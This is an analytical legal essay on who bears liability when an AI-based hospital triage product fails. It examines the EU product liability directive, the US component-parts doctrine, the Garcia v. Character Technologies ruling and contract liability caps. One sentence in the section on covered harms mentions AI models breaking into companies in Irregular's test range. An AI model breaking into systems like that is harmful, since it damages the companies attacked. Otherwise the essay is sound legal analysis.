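His best route under EU law is the new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). He would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have matching national laws in force by 9 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Portugal is late, the court would have to apply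 existing Portuguese law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

Under Article 4, software is a product. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, this includes software accessed through the cloud, and courts should treat AI developers as manufacturers. A component can be intangible, and it can also be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

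These definitions appear to cover a hosted model, but suppliers may dispute that. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* quotes Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, who argues that a model's features depend on how people use it. Suppliers might also argue that a model's output is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. MLex responds that *Krone* was a simpler case and involved a product rather than a component. That response is persuasive for the triage product, because the product ranks patients rather than just giving them information to read.

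Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a triage product sold to a hospital in Lisbon could not reliably read Portuguese, it would almost certainly be defective. The triage firm would be liable even if the fault lay in the model, because Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a product responsible for defective components it has integrated.

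The supplier is liable only if the model is itself defective and made the triage product defective. The supplier's documentation helps its case but isn't decisive, because the court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and under the recitals a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by adding warnings. The man could argue that a company selling a language model across Europe should expect customers to use it in Portuguese. The supplier could reply that uncertain accuracy in Portuguese doesn't endanger anyone until someone uses the model to rank patients.

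If the court found the model defective, the supplier could still rely on Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component maker that proves the product was defective because of its design or because of instructions its manufacturer gave. The defence looks strong here because the triage firm decided to put Portuguese messages through a model that nobody had tested on them. It would be weaker if the model also misread German, which the documentation covered, or if the supplier had recommended the model for hospitals in Lisbon.

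### Other products, later updates and proof

Suppose instead that the model reads Portuguese well, but the hospital's records system sends children's ages in months and the triage product reads them as years. The product would treat a 48-month-old child as a 48-year-old adult, although each program works as its maker specified. Article 7(2)(d) requires the court to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A triage product has to exchange data with records systems, so its maker should expect some of them to use different units. A court could find the product defective because it lacked a check for this, even though it met its specification. This provision comes closer than any other in the directive to describing an interface mismatch.

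A product may also become unsafe after its sale, for example if the supplier replaces the model with one that reads Portuguese less well. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose only after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, including software it lets another company supply. The triage firm would therefore be liable for an update it didn't make and may not have known about, although it might recover money from the supplier later. The release of a better version would not by itself make the old one defective.

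Proving a defect in a language model could be very difficult for a patient. Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what he has to prove is likely. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The man could submit his message in both languages and show the court the two rankings.

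The court must also presume a defect if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's high-risk requirements may count as such rules once they apply. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

These rules place much of the burden of a model's opacity on the companies, but they help less in deciding which company was at fault. The two rankings show that the triage product was probably unsafe in Lisbon, but they are equally consistent with a poor model and a poor choice of model.

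The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. Only individuals can claim, so the companies that AI models broke into from Irregular's test range could not.

### The component-parts doctrine in the United States

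American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, a component maker is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component itself is defective, and that defect causes the harm.
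- The component maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

This limit exists because makers of sound components would otherwise be liable for every bad design that used those components. They would have to review their customers' products, even though the customers are already responsible for them.

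The New Jersey Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996). The defendant had built a metal tank without safety devices for a coffee plant, following a customer's specifications. Hot water from the tank burned a worker. The court held that if a part is not dangerous until the owner builds it into a larger system, its maker is not strictly liable when the owner or assembler fails to install safety devices. It made an exception for specifications so obviously dangerous that following them would be unreasonable.

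If the triage product had injured a patient in an American hospital, the supplier would have a similar defence, because it sold the same access to every customer and stated the model's limits. That defence would be weaker if the supplier's engineers had helped the triage firm adapt the model for Portuguese-speaking patients, which could count as substantial participation.

A federal court in Florida considered how the doctrine applies to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 the judge let her claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) reports her allegations that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, that Google helped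 integrate its models into the app, that this integration made the app defective, and that Google gave Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure.

Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in the app or any substantial participation by Google in integrating one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Google also denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it" in a statement quoted in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. At this stage, the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that Google did any of these things.

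The alleged relationship was much closer than that of an ordinary supplier and its customer. Two engineers had worked on the technology at Google before it was used in the app. The judge relied on the allegation about cloud access together with the others, so the ruling does not establish that a supplier participates in a customer's design merely by renting it computing power. Many companies rent computing power to the developers who use their models, so a rule that broad would cover a large share of suppliers.

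*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the law on component suppliers to propose factors for courts to weigh. These are each company's relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system runs, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how far each company contributed to the harm. In the triage case, most of these factors point to the integrator, which knew the patients' language and could have run an inexpensive test. Expertise points to the supplier, and foreseeability could point to either company. Because the factors have no set weights, companies can predict with little certainty how a court would divide responsibility.

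Other proposals would hold model makers responsible more often. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to develop the law of negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. One of his suggestions is to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can identify the faulty part. The EU directive's presumptions work in a similar way.

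The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat developers of frontier models as manufacturers under product liability law unless another party had substantially altered the model. A triage firm that only wrote prompts would probably not have done so, and the developer could not then avoid liability by pointing to the firm's product. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, and the court would consider the developer's testing before release, among other factors. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would also extend liability to companies that deploy an AI system and substantially alter or misuse it.

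### Who has the information

Davis and colleagues object that integrators can be held responsible for failures even though they have little control over the models they depend on. They argue that without rules for passing information and access down the supply chain, integrators will struggle to examine the safety problems they inherit. The AI Act now contains some such rules, but the main ones do not yet apply.

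Defenders of suppliers emphasise that the integrator chooses how a component is used. De Cazotte makes a version of this argument about model features, and the component-parts doctrine rests on a similar idea. The triage case supports the suppliers' side, since only the triage firm and the hospital knew that the patients would write in Portuguese.

Each side is right about one of the two facts needed to predict the failure: that the patients would write in Portuguese, and that the model might read it badly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) starts from this division of knowledge. Integrators know how the parts of their system interact, while suppliers know about coming updates and new risks. Schnurr accepts the view of several observers that in complex supply chains, providers of high-risk systems can't meet all their duties alone.

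The difficulty grows when more companies are involved. Suppose the triage firm reaches the model through a cloud host, and its product also calls an outside search engine. The firm may have no contract with the model maker, and the search company may not know that a hospital depends on it. Article 25(4) seems to call for a separate agreement between the triage firm and each supplier. Schnurr would require agreements only between companies that deal with each other directly. The host would collect what it needs from the model maker and pass it on to the triage firm.

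Schnurr's plan is easier to carry out and would prevent the rules for high-risk systems from spreading to every online service. But it adds handoffs, and information can be lost at each one. The host would have to know which facts about the model matter to a triage product it has never seen. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely specifies what companies further up the chain owe each other, and asks regulators for guidance.

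He also proposes limits on what integrators can demand. A request should serve a specific duty under the Act, but an integrator should be able to ask for more about a component that strongly affects the system's risks. By that standard, the triage firm could ask for the model's results for each language, because the model does the ranking. If the supplier considered these results too sensitive to publish, it could share them under a confidentiality agreement, or a trusted third party could check them.

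Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers avoid the duty to cooperate by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, even after the Omnibus. His exception would not protect a supplier that advertised its model to hospitals or knowingly accepted a high-risk use. It would protect suppliers from duties they never expected, but an integrator could lose access to a good model, or use it in breach of the terms with no right to information about it. Apple and Microsoft, among others, supported the project that his paper was part of, though he writes in a personal capacity.

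### How terms of service move the cost

Suppliers usually write the contract, and a small integrator can rarely change it. Standard terms for hosted models commonly offer the service "as is", make the customer responsible for checking the output, and cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Many also require the customer to cover claims that arise from its own product.

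A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* advises companies to check whether their contracts address the "squeezed middle". The triage firm could be in this position if the hospital requires it to promise that the product is accurate, while the supplier promises nothing about the model.

Terms like these bind the companies but not the patient. Article 15 of the directive prevents a company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. Under Article 12, if both companies are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either.

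Suppose a court holds both companies liable for 900,000 euros, which national law would normally split equally between them. The supplier's terms cap what it owes the triage firm at the past year's fees, which were 40,000 euros. The man collects the full amount from the triage firm. Without the cap, the firm could recover 450,000 euros from the supplier. If the cap is valid under national law, the firm recovers 40,000 euros and bears the other 860,000.

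The man could instead collect the money from the supplier. The supplier might then recover it from the triage firm under its contract terms, but if the firm is bankrupt, the supplier bears the whole 900,000. A supplier with many small customers therefore has a financial reason to care how they use its model, even if its contract places the risk on them.

Article 12(2) of the directive also lets an integrator agree in advance, by contract, not to reclaim compensation from a small or very small company whose software component is defective. Developers who publish free and open-source software outside any commercial activity need no such agreement, because the directive does not apply to their software. A manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.
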